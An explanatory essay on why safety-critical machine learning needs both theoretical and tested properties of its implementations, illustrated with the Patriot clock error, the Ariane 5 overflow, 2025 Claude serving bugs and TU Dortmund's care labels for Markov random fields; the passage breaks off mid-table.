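# Why safety-critical machine learning needs verifiable static and dynamic properties of its implementations

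## Static and dynamic properties, and the argument for checking both

Safety-critical machine learning is the use of programs that learn from data in systems whose failure can kill or injure people, such as aircraft, cars and medical devices. Engineers in these fields expect the supplier of an ordinary part, such as a valve or a bearing, to document its properties and show that the delivered part has them. Some computer scientists argue that a learned component should meet the same expectation. They say the documents must cover both what the mathematics of the learning method guarantees and what a particular program does on a particular machine.

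Learned components seldom come with certificates of validity. *Reduced-Order Models* (2026) contrasts them with older methods for simulating physical systems, such as the cooling of a building. A classical simplified linear model came with a certificate that showed, before anyone relied on an answer, whether the model was valid for that question. There is no accepted way to construct an equivalent certificate for a neural network that predicts the same physics.

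### From a formula to a running program

Take a small neural network that warns a driver of a collision. Its inputs are the gap to the car ahead, *g*, in metres, and the closing speed, *v*, in metres per second. It computes two intermediate numbers and combines them into a score:

h₁ = max(0, 2v − g)
h₂ = max(0, g − v)
y = h₁ − 0.5h₂

A positive score sounds the alarm. With a gap of 30 metres and a closing speed of 20 metres per second, both intermediate numbers are 10, the score is 5 and the alarm sounds. At 60 metres and the same speed, the score is −20 and the alarm does not sound. The formula with its numbers filled in is the *model*, and the six multipliers (2, −1, 1, −1, 1 and −0.5) are its *weights*. In a real network, *training* adjusts the weights until the scores fit a collection of recorded examples. Computing a score for new inputs is *inference*. Larger networks are built the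 same way, with up to billions of weights.

Several steps separate the formula from an alarm in a car:

1. A developer writes the formula in a *training framework*, a software library such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, and trains it there. The model as it exists in this software is the *trained model*.
2. The developer exports it to a file that other tools can read, commonly in a format called ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange).
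3. A *compiler*, a program that translates a description of a computation into machine instructions, produces code for the *target hardware*, the chip that will do the work in the vehicle. Along the way the tools may merge layers of the network, choose among several algorithms for one operation, or replace the weights with 8-bit integers to save memory.
4. The chip runs the code on sensor readings that other code has already rescaled. The program in this final form is the *deployed model*; aviation papers call it the target model.

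The program can diverge from the formula at each step. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, call the resulting mismatch the implementation gap. Researchers prove a property of the ONNX file and assume that it also holds for the original program. Cordeiro and colleagues report that the conversion to ONNX is largely manual and unverified. The format is also loosely specified, and its documentation defines convolution, the basic operation of image networks, in one sentence, as an operator that "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output". They also cite two measurements of the total effect. One group found a 2.9% difference in accuracy when it repeated the same training run on different platforms, and another found a 6% difference when it compared whole image-recognition pipelines, including camera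 noise.

### Two kinds of property

A *static property* is one that someone can establish without running the program, from theory, the literature or analysis of the model. The warning network has one that takes a line of algebra. If the gap reading changes by one metre and the speed stays the same, h₁ and h₂ each change by at most 1, so the score changes by at most 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. That figure is a *bound*, a limit that a quantity provably never exceeds (or, in a requirement, must never exceed), and it holds for every gap and every speed. Properties of this type go by the name of robustness. In general form, a network *f* is robust around an input x̂ if

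for every x, ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε implies ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ,

where the double bars measure distance and ε and δ are small constants.

Other static properties belong to the method. An *error bound* limits how far the error rate measured on a sample can lie from the true rate. Hoeffding's inequality, published in 1963, implies that for n independent test cases, the probability of missing the true rate by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). A developer using this bound needs 18,445 cases to be 95% sure of being within one percentage point of the true rate, and about 1.84 million to be within a tenth of a point. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) uses a bound that also holds for any distribution of the data, and describes the resulting sample size as a pessimistic worst case that grows quadratically as the tolerance shrinks. Hoeffding's bound also assumes that the test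 cases come from the same conditions as later use, which is an empirical claim about things like roads and weather.

Theory also gives growth rates. A layer of n units that feeds another layer of n units needs n² multiplications, so its running time is O(n²), and doubling n quadruples the work. O-notation drops constant factors, so it doesn't show whether the work takes a millisecond or an hour.

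A *dynamic property* belongs to a given program on given hardware and can be observed when the program runs. Examples are running time, memory use, energy use and numerical output. The terms "static" and "dynamic" in this sense come from a labelling scheme for learning methods proposed in *The Care Label Concept* (Morik, Kotthaus and colleagues, 2021). *Yes we care!* (Morik, Kotthaus and colleagues, 2022) notes that time and memory can vary by orders of magnitude across machines that run the same abstract method. For example, one developer may train a network on a graphics processor (GPU) that draws several hundred watts, and another on a microcontroller with 256 kilobytes of memory.

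Dynamic properties can need bounds too. A brake controller must produce its answer before a deadline, so its engineers want the *worst-case execution time*, an upper limit on how long the program can take on given hardware, over all permitted inputs and hardware states. The average time of a thousand runs does not give this limit.

To *verify* a product is to confirm that it meets its *specification*, a precise statement of what it must do. To *validate* it is to find out whether it does what the customer intended where the customer will use it. To *test* it is to run it on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. To *prove* a property is to derive it from stated assumptions for every permitted input. The distinction between verifying and validating comes from NASA's systems engineering handbook, which also notes that testing yields data only at discrete points.

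A *bound check* joins the two kinds of property by testing in software whether an implementation behaves consistently with its theoretical bound. Proofs about networks come from other tools. A *sound verifier* never reports a false property as true, but this guarantee usually applies to the mathematical model. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) treats verifying the deployed network as a different problem. *Semantics preservation*, the requirement that the deployed model keep the properties engineers verified on the trained model, would connect the two.

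### Arithmetic that depends on the order

The numbers a program puts out may seem an odd thing to list beside seconds and megabytes, since the formula ought to fix them. It does not, because computers handle real numbers in *floating-point arithmetic*, a binary relative of scientific notation with a fixed number of significant digits. Single precision, the usual format in training, keeps 24 binary digits, and double precision keeps 53. After each operation the hardware rounds the result to a number that it can store. Consider the sum

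2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴.

The exact value of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1, but a computer working from left to right in single precision gets 0. Just above 2²⁴, which is 16,777,216, single precision can store only even integers. The sum 16,777,217 is midway between two of these, and the standard rule for ties rounds it down to 16,777,216 before the subtraction. Double precision gives 1 because it can store 16,777,217 exactly. Single precision also gives 1 if the program subtracts first, as in 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1.

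The order of addition can also change the result for small numbers. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly above the stored value of 0.6, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) equals it exactly. An alarm set to sound above 0.6 would go off only with the first order.

A neural network's computation consists mostly of long sums. The hardware and software that run the model together determine the order of the additions, as *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) explains; the model's developer does not choose it. A GPU may split one sum across thousands of parallel lanes and then combine the partial sums, while an ordinary processor adds the terms in sequence. *OPEN-1B* (2026) therefore distinguishes determinism from reproducibility, since a program can give identical results every time it runs on one device and still give different results on another. According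 to NVIDIA's documentation for its neural-network library, no routine guarantees bit-identical results across chip architectures. The order of additions explains only part of these differences. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that the matrix units in successive generations of NVIDIA chips truncate intermediate results in different ways, which NVIDIA does not officially document.

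For most inputs, a difference in the last digit changes no decision, but it can change one near a threshold, and a proof has to cover those inputs too. As Cordeiro and colleagues note, verifying a floating-point network requires knowing the order of all its operations, which an ONNX file does not record. Switching to integers helps, because integer sums are the same in any order as long as they stay within range. But the mainstream verifiers work with real numbers, and integer networks need a different mathematical treatment.

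### The argument in premises

The case for demanding both kinds of evidence runs as follows.

1. When the component fails, the harm is severe.
2. The people who depend on the component cannot inspect it.
3. Theory constrains the method but not the program that implements it.
4. Tests cover the program, but only on the inputs that someone tried.
5. So a component on which lives depend needs both: static properties established for the method or model, and checks that the program on its own hardware has them.

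More severe potential harm justifies requiring more evidence, as aviation already does through *assurance levels* based on how bad a failure would be. Morik and colleagues have in mind people who want to use a learned model as they use a washing machine, relying on guaranteed properties without studying how it works. Expertise would be of limited help to them, because a reader can see what the six weights of the warning network do, but nobody can understand a million weights by reading through them.

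A well-known example from outside machine learning shows that a correct theory does not guarantee a correct program. Binary search finds an entry in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range in which it can lie. Jon Bentley's textbook version came with a proof of correctness and tests, but Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported that it had contained an error for two decades. The program found the midpoint by adding the two ends of the range and dividing by two. This is mathematically correct, but on a machine whose largest integer is 2,147,483,647, adding 1.2 billion and 1.5 billion gives a negative number, and the program looks for an entry at a negative position. The error could appear only in lists of about a billion entries or more, which were inconceivable when Bentley wrote. Bloch had put the same line into Java's standard library, where it remained for about nine years before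 it broke someone's program.

Testing every input can be infeasible even for a simple component. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform almost none of them in its working life, but nobody could predict which, so all had to be correct. Dijkstra concluded that tests can reveal bugs but can never show that none remain. He also noted that if each of N parts is correct with probability p, the whole is correct with probability pᴺ. For a thousand parts at 99.9% each, that is about 37%. Testing is still necessary, and the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) calls testing and simulation crucial where failures have severe consequences, even though they provide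 no formal guarantee.

This conclusion is weaker than it may look, because checking a bound is itself a test and covers only the inputs that someone tried. Theory does give the tester something definite to look for. If running time should grow with the square of the input size according to theory but grows with the cube, the program is faulty even if every answer so far has been correct. Covering every input would take a proof about the code that includes the machine's arithmetic among its assumptions. Some people doubted such proofs because real computers round numbers, and Dijkstra advised them to state at the start which properties the arithmetic must have. He had learned this from an early programming system in which his team let "x = y" count as true when two numbers differed only in the last digit. They found that a = b and b = c no longer implied a = c.

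### What critics reject

The critics considered here can accept all four premises but dispute three assumptions behind the conclusion: that the component is the right thing to certify, that a specification exists to check it against, and that the checking is worth the resources it takes.

Nancy Leveson, a leading writer on system safety, says in *Engineering a Safer World*, "Safety is a system property, not a component property" (quoted in the review *System safety engineering*, 2014). On this view, accidents come from interactions among a system's parts. The warning network could satisfy every documented bound, and the driver could still crash because the radio drowned out the alarm. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026), a survey of large models that control robots, likewise finds that verification added to a finished model covers only part of the safety problem and degrades when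 conditions differ from those in training.

Leveson also raises the objection about specifications in *Are you sure your software will not kill anyone?* (2020), arguing that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements and that formal verification can show only the consistency of two formal models (both statements are excerpted by the blogger egdaylight). Software proved to meet a bad requirement can still be unsafe. Learned components are difficult to specify at all, since developers often train a network precisely because they cannot write down what it should compute. They can name an *operational design domain*, the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as dry motorways by day, but it is harder to define that domain as a mathematical set of camera images. Cordeiro and colleagues observe that in most cases no precise definition of the expected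 inputs exists, so specifications cover small regions around each training example instead.

People have long disputed whether verification is worth the time and money. Dijkstra wrote a long proof that a two-line search loop was correct, then admitted that the pomp of the proof infuriated him and that a programmer who had to write one for every simple loop would never finish a program of any size. NASA's handbook warns that verification can drive a project's cost and schedule. For neural networks, Cordeiro and colleagues reported in 2025 that tools for verifying ordinary software struggled with the scale and complexity of the code, and that automated testing was more effective, though it could not prove correctness. Critics who think verification demands too much may prefer a *run-time monitor*, a separate component that watches the system in use and switches control to a simpler backup when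 a safety condition is about to fail. *Reduced-Order Models* accepts this as the correct design for the whole system, but points out that it requires a monitor that someone can verify.

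## Three systems whose running code departed from the design: Patriot, Ariane 5 and Claude

Investigators documented three failures in enough detail to ask which check would have prevented each. In 1991 a Patriot missile battery failed to track an incoming missile. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up in flight, and in 2025 Anthropic's language model Claude gave some users degraded answers for several weeks. The Patriot and Ariane software did not use machine learning. Claude is a learned model but was not a safety-critical system. It is included because its output was wrong even though the model itself had not changed.

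### Patriot at Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile struck an army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery guarding the nearby air base did not fire. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), traces the failure to how the battery's computer converted time.

When the radar detects something that looks like a Scud, the software uses the object's velocity and the time of the last detection to predict where it should appear next. The software then processes radar returns only from that area, the *range gate*. If an object appears there, the system treats it as a Scud and tracks it. If the gate is in the wrong place, the system finds nothing and drops the target.

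The computer's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number. To get seconds, the program multiplied the count by 0.1, which has no finite binary form, just as one third has no finite decimal form:

0.1 = 0.000110011001100110011001100… in binary.

The registers held only 24 bits. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, an article from July 1992, worked out from GAO's figures that the program cut the number off after 23 binary places. That left 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), so each tick of the clock lost

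0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.000000095 seconds.

The battery had been running for over 100 hours. One hundred hours contain 3.6 million ticks, and the loss adds up to

3,600,000 × 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.3433 seconds.

GAO converts this into a range gate 687 metres off target, which implies a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At the Scud speed GAO gives elsewhere, 3,750 miles per hour, the shift would be about 575 metres. Either figure is several times what Patriot could tolerate, because the system lost its target once the gate had shifted by half. By GAO's table, that meant a shift of about 137 metres, reached after 20 hours of running.

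Skeel noticed that this arithmetic alone does not explain the failure. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both times are too small by one part in a million, so is the difference. For pulses one second apart, the resulting error in a Scud's position is under two millimetres. Skeel later found that programmers adapting the software to fast ballistic missiles had added a more accurate routine for converting the time, but had missed some of the about half a dozen places that needed it. The errors would have cancelled if every place had kept the old conversion. Instead, the program subtracted a truncated time from an accurate one, which left the whole 0.3433-second error in the result.

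The designers had also built the Patriot to move often, to run for only a few hours at one site and to shoot at aircraft flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour. In the Gulf War, the batteries stayed in fixed positions. Two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli recordings that showed a 20% shift of the range gate after eight hours. Because the shift grows in proportion to time, it would reach the 50% limit after about 20 hours, but GAO found that officials never used the data to work out a limit. They assumed that nobody ran a battery for that long. They wrote a correction, and on 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without giving a number of hours. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. *Deadly Round-Off Error* (Saǧlam, 2016) reports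 that the software cassettes had been in Riyadh since 24 February but did not have the highest delivery priority.

The Patriot failure was a fault of both the code and the assumptions about how the system would be used. An endurance test that left the real computer on for a day and then gave it simulated Scuds to track would have caught it. The Army carried out an endurance test after the war. A calculation from the design alone might have given false reassurance, because the clock errors cancel when a program converts time the same way throughout. Finding the fault required running the modified program or reading every place where it converted the time. Even a correct clock might not have saved the barracks, since Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

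### Ariane 5 flight 501, 1996

On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 flew normally for about 37 seconds, then veered off course, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) reconstructs the sequence of events from telemetry and from the memory of two onboard computers recovered near the launch site.

These computers were the rocket's *inertial reference systems*, which measure its orientation and movement. One was active and the other was on standby, with identical hardware and software. Each ran a program that aligned its sensors before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, when its results were no longer meaningful. The program calculated a quantity related to horizontal velocity as a 64-bit floating-point number and converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can only hold values from −32,768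 to 32,767. On this flight the value was too large, and the conversion raised an error.

The Ariane 5 software detected its overflow, unlike the binary search that Bloch described, in which an oversized sum silently turned negative, but its response led to the loss of the rocket. The specification required an inertial computer to shut down after any such error, on the assumption that errors come from random hardware faults and that the backup would take over. But the backup was running the same program on the same flight and had shut down about 0.05 seconds earlier. The active unit then sent out a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer read as flight data, so it swung the engine nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from the airflow, the boosters separated, and the self-destruct system fired.

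Engineers had already analysed every operation that could raise this kind of error and found seven variables at risk. They protected only four, to keep the computer's workload within the 80% limit they had set. They reasoned that the other three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

The reasoning about horizontal velocity was correct for Ariane 4, the older rocket for which the software was written. On its trajectory, the variable could not come near the limit in the first 40 seconds. Ariane 5 accelerated harder at the start and built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. For example, a value that peaked at 8,000 on Ariane 4 and grew in proportion to velocity would reach 40,000 on Ariane 5, above the signed 16-bit maximum of 32,767. The static property "this number fits in 16 bits" depended on Ariane 4's trajectory as well as the software, and the successful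 flights had all followed that kind of trajectory, so neither was evidence that the same code would work on a different one.

Nobody had written this condition where a reviewer would find it. The Board found no justification in the source code for leaving the variables unprotected, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements. The unit could therefore have passed a faithful test against its specification.

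The alignment program did not need to run in flight. It kept running after liftoff because of a requirement more than ten years old, which let earlier Ariane rockets resume a countdown after a late hold without repeating an alignment of 45 minutes or more. Controllers used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation sequence and did not need it, but the engineers kept it to keep the software common with Ariane 4.

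The simplest check that could have caught the fault was to calculate the variable along the predicted Ariane 5 trajectory and compare it with 32,767, but the Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data in this way. Engineers could also have put the real unit on a turntable and fed it simulated acceleration signals for the planned flight, which the Board concluded would have exposed the failure. The partners simulated complete flights many times, but with software models in place of the inertial units. They had planned to include the real units but dropped the plan in 1992, partly because they regarded the units as already qualified. After the accident, simulations that used the unit's software and the actual trajectory reproduced the failure.

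The Ariane 5 failure came mainly from wrong assumptions about how the software would be used. The programmers deliberately left the conversion unprotected, and the supplier followed the specification in making the computer shut down. The Board blamed "specification and design errors", which fits Leveson's view that software accidents begin in the requirements. Proving that the conversion never overflowed would have required assuming a limit on horizontal velocity, and someone would then have had to ask whether Ariane 5 would stay within it.

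### Claude, August and September 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and aims for answers of equal quality on all three. In August 2025 users began to complain that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the decline to three overlapping faults in the software that serves the model.

The fault with the best-documented reach was in routing. From 5 August, some short requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had configured for very long inputs. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A load-balancing change on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Separately, from 25 August, a wrong setting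 on the TPU servers occasionally gave high probability to words that did not belong, so an English answer might contain a Thai greeting.

The remaining fault, also on TPUs, was in choosing the next *token*, a word or part of a word. A language model writes one token at a time, calculating a probability for every possible token and then drawing one at random from the most probable. The serving program finds the most probable tokens with an operation called *top-k*. Exact top-k was slow on TPUs, so Anthropic used an approximate version.

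Chern, Hechtman and colleagues (2022), in *TPU-KNN*, published such an algorithm for these chips. It distributes the candidates among L bins, keeps only the best one in each bin and sorts the winners. Some high-ranking candidates lose because they share a bin with a better one. Chern and colleagues put the expected share of the true top K that survives at

((L − 1)/L)^(K−1).

JAX, Google's library for numerical computing, has a default recall target of 95%. To meet that target for the top 50 candidates, the formula requires at least 956 bins. The design has two static properties: the user can set the average recall, and the best candidate always survives because no bin contains a better one. However, the code on Anthropic's servers sometimes lost the best candidate.

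Anthropic had first seen the most probable token disappear in December 2024, that time because of mixed precision. The model calculated probabilities in a 16-bit format, bf16, which keeps only 8 significant binary digits. The TPU's vector processor works natively in 32 bits, and by default the compiler may convert some operations to 32 bits to save time. As a result, operations that should have agreed on the most probable token worked with different numbers. In a simplified case, one step finds in 32 bits that the highest probability is 0.4005. Another step searches the 16-bit list for a token with at least that probability, but the same token is listed there at 0.4004. No token qualifies, so the most probable one is dropped. As with the Patriot's clock, the error arose because only some operations were given extra accuracy.

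Engineers added a workaround in December. On 26 August 2025 they deployed a rewrite that fixed the precision problem, and they removed the workaround because they believed it was no longer needed. The workaround had been hiding a separate bug. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the compiled approximate top-k returned completely wrong results, although the same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before and after the top-k operation, and even on whether debugging tools were on.

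Anthropic has not published the share of requests that this bug affected. Its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), mentions only "some" requests between 26 August and 5 September. Anthropic confirmed the bug in the model Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Opus 3 and some Sonnet 4 traffic, though engineers could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4. The company rolled the change back and switched to exact top-k. It had used an approximation because the exact version was prohibitively slow, but its engineers found during the investigation that this was no longer true.

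Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and the symptoms differed between platforms. The company also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. A fault as small as the routing error can be hard to detect from an average score. If all of the 0.8% of requests that were misrouted had produced wrong answers, accuracy would have fallen by 0.8 percentage points. By Hoeffding's inequality, a tester needs about 28,800 cases to measure accuracy to within 0.8 points with 95% confidence.

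A bound check on the top-k operation would have needed far fewer samples. Engineers could have run the approximate and exact versions on the same probabilities and checked that both returned the most probable token. A single missing token would have revealed the bug. The test would have had to run on TPUs in the full serving program, at the batch sizes used in production, because the bug could disappear under other conditions. The fault was in the compiler and the program around the model, and users had done nothing unusual to trigger it.

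Such a check covers only a small part of the system. In April 2026 Anthropic traced another decline in Claude Code to three changes in the product around the model, and confirmed that the software running the model was unaffected. According to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, one change was meant to clear old reasoning once from a session that had been idle for an hour. A bug made it clear reasoning at every later turn as well, which made Claude seem forgetful. A correct top-k would not have prevented this bug, which had passed code reviews by people and by programs, as well as unit tests and end-to-end tests.

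## Care labels: testing an implementation against its theory

The bound check that could have caught Anthropic's top-k bug covers a single operation. Computer scientists at TU Dortmund University in Germany have proposed similar checks for whole learning methods. In papers from 2021 and 2022, Morik and colleagues describe a *care label*, a card styled like the washing instructions in clothes. The upper half grades what theory establishes about the method. The lower half shows how one implementation of the method behaved on one machine, with a check mark for each theoretical property whose test it passed. They compare the design to refrigerators, which all have the same task but differ by brand in noise and power use. A test can show whether a particular refrigerator stays cold enough to keep bacteria from growing quickly.

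### Grades from theory

The theoretical half of a care label has five categories. *Expressivity* covers the range of functions or distributions a method can represent and whether it gives a measure of its uncertainty. *Usability* depends mostly on how many settings the user must choose. *Reliability* covers error bounds and similar guarantees, and the last two categories are the growth rates of running time and memory. Experts maintain a database of yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the method gives exact results in theory. A method gets an A in a category if it meets all or most of the criteria, a B if it meets a majority, a C if it meets fewer than half, and a D if it meets few or none. Serious drawbacks can lower the grade. Accuracy is not a category because it depends on the data and no method is best on every problem.

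Most methods consist of interchangeable components, so the database has a separate grade for each one. A combination receives the worst grade among its components.

Google's model cards and IBM's FactSheets, both from 2019, are older than care labels and have a similar purpose. Each describes one trained model for a specific use, in text and tables. According to Morik and colleagues, neither tests whether the program complies with theory or covers different hardware. A 2020 tool for tracking the energy use of learning experiments covers different hardware but does not test compliance with theory. Written results alone can mislead. Morik and colleagues cite a 2019 re-examination of neural recommendation systems in which simple rules of thumb beat leading methods and many published results could not be reproduced.

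### A Markov random field

Morik and colleagues tried the full scheme on *Markov random fields*, a family of models with a well-developed theory. These models are used for tasks such as medical diagnosis and filling gaps in satellite images. A Markov random field gives a probability to every combination of values that a set of variables can take. Its structure is a graph with one point, or *vertex*, per variable and an edge between each pair of variables that influence each other directly. Two variables without an edge between them are independent once the values of all the others are fixed.

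A *clique* is a set of vertices that all have edges to one another. In a square grid, the largest cliques are pairs of neighbours. For each clique C, a function ψ_C gives a positive weight to every combination of values its members can take. The probability of a complete assignment x is

P(x) = (1/Z) ∏_C ψ_C(x_C), where Z = Σ_x ∏_C ψ_C(x_C).

The constant Z adds up the weights of all possible assignments, so that the probabilities sum to 1.

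The smallest grid, 2×2, has four variables at the corners of a square. Suppose each is 0 or 1, and a side of the square has weight 4 if its two ends agree and weight 1 if they differ. Of the 16 assignments, two (all 0 and all 1) have four agreeing sides and a weight of 4⁴ = 256 each. Twelve have two agreeing sides and a weight of 16, and two have no agreeing sides and a weight of 1. This gives

Z = 2 × 256 + 12 × 16 + 2 × 1 = 706.

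The two ends of a given side agree in both of the heaviest assignments and in six of the twelve middle ones, so they agree with probability (512 + 96)/706, or about 86.1%.

For these models, *inference* means calculating probabilities like this one. Adding up every assignment is easy for a 2×2 grid, but a 14×14 grid has 2¹⁹⁶ assignments, about 10⁵⁹. The *junction tree* algorithm still gets the exact answer. It groups the variables into overlapping clusters that form a tree and passes results along the branches. The computation it needs grows exponentially with the *width* of the tree, which depends on the size of the largest cluster. In a square grid of two-valued variables, adding one row and one column roughly doubles the largest table the algorithm has to fill.

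*Loopy belief propagation* is a cheaper approximation. It repeatedly passes small tables of numbers along the edges of the original graph until they stop changing. Its running time is

O(I · |E| · X² · N),

where I is the number of rounds, |E| the number of edges, X the number of values a variable can take and N the largest number of neighbours. A 14×14 grid has 364 edges, so with two values and up to four neighbours, each round takes on the order of 364 × 4 × 4 = 5,824 steps.

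The result is exact on a graph without loops, but the 2×2 grid is a loop. There, the algorithm gives a probability of 4/(4 + 1) = 80% that two neighbours agree, instead of the correct 86.1%. The other three sides of the square also make the two neighbours more likely to agree, and the approximation leaves out this indirect influence. In general there is no bound on the size of such errors.

The grades reflect this trade-off. In the table, a dash means a category does not apply to a component. The likelihood measures how well the model fits its training data, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to improve the fit.

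| Component or combination | Expressivity | Usability | Reliability | Running time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov random field | A | B | A | – | B |
| Likelihood | – | – | A | – | – |
| Gradient descent | – | A | A | A | A |
| Junction tree | – | A | A | D | D |
| Loopy belief propagation | – | C | D | B | A |
| **Label with junction tree** | A | B | A | D | D |
| **Label with loopy belief propagation** | A | C | D | B | B |

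Ten experts set the grades by majority vote, with ties decided in the method's favour. This tie rule is odd for safety-critical use, because if half the experts think a component deserves a lower grade, that is a reason for caution. Caution is also why a combination of components takes the worst grade among them. The running-time grades are based on published growth rates, so they leave less room for opinion than the usability grades. Loopy belief propagation, for example, got a C for usability because it is hard to know when to stop it.

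### Testing the program

For the lower half of the label, Morik and colleagues tested pxpy, a software library that implements both algorithms. They ran it on a workstation with an Intel Xeon W-2155 processor and 64 gigabytes of memory. They generated the test data themselves from grids of two-valued variables, ranging from 2×2 to 15×15, so they knew the correct distribution.

The *probability recovery check* gives the program the true weights and compares the probabilities it calculates with the correct ones. The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

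D = Σ p ln(p/q),

where p is a correct probability and q is the program's. D is zero when the two distributions are identical. The program passes if the largest divergence anywhere in the graph is below a threshold, which the 2021 paper prints as 10e-3, or 0.01. For a side of the 2×2 square, loopy belief propagation gives

D = 0.861 ln(0.861/0.800) + 0.139 ln(0.139/0.200) ≈ 0.013,

and fails. If agreeing sides have a weight of 2 instead of 4, the correct probability is 68.3%, the approximation is 66.7%, D is about 0.0006 and the same algorithm passes. The experiments were similarly mixed: loopy belief propagation passed the reliability tests on some data sets but failed on most, so it did not get the reliability check mark. The junction tree program did.

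The errors the check can find depend on which probabilities it compares. The 2021 version compares probabilities for single vertices, and the 2022 version compares them for cliques. In the 2×2 example, each single vertex is equally likely to be 0 or 1 under both algorithms, so the 2021 version would pass loopy belief propagation no matter how wrong its probabilities for pairs were.

The correct probabilities in the 2021 version also come from the junction tree algorithm. If the program under test and the reference share code, a bug in that code distorts both and goes unnoticed. Summing over all assignments would provide an independent reference, but only for small grids, since a 5×5 grid already has 33.6 million assignments.

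The check also covers less than the theory behind the reliability grade. That theory bounds the error of a distribution learned from a given number of examples, whereas the check gives the program the true weights and so tests only its inference.

The *convergence check* tests learning. The program fits a model to samples, using the correct graph, and the check measures the size of the *gradient*, which is how steeply the fit would still improve if the weights changed. For this kind of model with exact inference, a gradient of zero means that the weights are the best possible. The program passes if the size of the gradient is below a threshold, and the junction tree program passed.

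To check running time and memory, the researchers measured both on grids of increasing size and looked for the type of curve that best fits the measurements. In the 2021 paper the fit minimises

Σ (y − f(x, θ))² + λR(θ)

over a set of candidate curves f and their coefficients θ. Here x is the input size, y is the measured time or memory, and λR is a penalty on the coefficients. The candidates include a straight line, ax + b, a quadratic, ax² + bx + c, and an exponential, a·exp(bx) + c. A plain comparison of errors would not be enough, because a quadratic with a = 0 is a straight line and so can always fit at least as well as one. For the 2022 paper the researchers also split the measurements into separate groups and repeated the fit on each. The best-fitting curves agreed with theory, and both algorithms received check marks for time and memory.

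These are the measurements for the 14×14 grid, which the researchers repeated ten times:

| | Junction tree | Loopy belief propagation |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | 9.86 seconds | 599.84 microseconds |
| Memory | 157.28 megabytes | 76.99 megabytes |
| Energy | 416.88 watt-seconds | 0.02063 watt-seconds |
| Reliability check mark | yes | no |
| Time and memory check marks | yes | yes |

The junction tree, which is exact, took about 16,000 times as long as the faster algorithm and used about 20,000 times as much energy. Nearly all of the energy difference comes from the running time, because the processor drew about 42 watts for the junction tree and 34 for the faster algorithm. The junction tree suits a user who needs guaranteed probabilities and can wait ten seconds. On this machine it is too slow for a controller that must answer every few milliseconds, and the label shows that the faster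 algorithm has no guarantee.

A curve fitted to grids of up to 225 vertices does not prove a bound. The check would have classed a program as quadratic even if it took n² + 2ⁿ⁻³⁰ steps on a grid with sides of length n. At n = 15, the exponential term adds 0.00003 steps to 225, which no measurement could detect. At n = 50, it adds about a million steps to 2,500. Bloch's binary search failed only on lists of about a billion entries, so it would also have passed any test on small inputs.

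The check can still expose a common kind of mistake, such as an unnecessary loop that changes the growth rate at ordinary sizes. But the experiments don't show how often it would, because neither program turned out to violate its theory. Loopy belief propagation failed a test of exactness, but the theory did not guarantee that it would pass. Planting known faults in the library and counting how many the checks caught would have been a stronger test.

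### Image classifiers

Labels for neural networks apply to one trained model on one data set rather than to a whole type of network, because Morik and colleagues found no usable theory that distinguishes one type of deep network from another. The general bounds are the same for different types, and calculating properties from the theory takes too much computation. Researchers can prove things about some individual networks, but such proofs are not enough to grade a whole type. The upper half of the label lists published or calculated figures, such as accuracy and the number of arithmetic operations. In the lower half, robustness tests replace the reliability checks.

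The 2021 paper applies this to four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The fourth network, VGG11, was the largest, with 15.23 billion operations per image. The other three had these results on the Xeon processor:

| Network | Operations per image (billions) | Time per image (milliseconds) | Energy per image (watt-seconds) | Memory (gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
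| AlexNet | 1.43 | 10.52 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| ResNet-18 | 3.64 | 31.41 | 1.50 | 0.65 |
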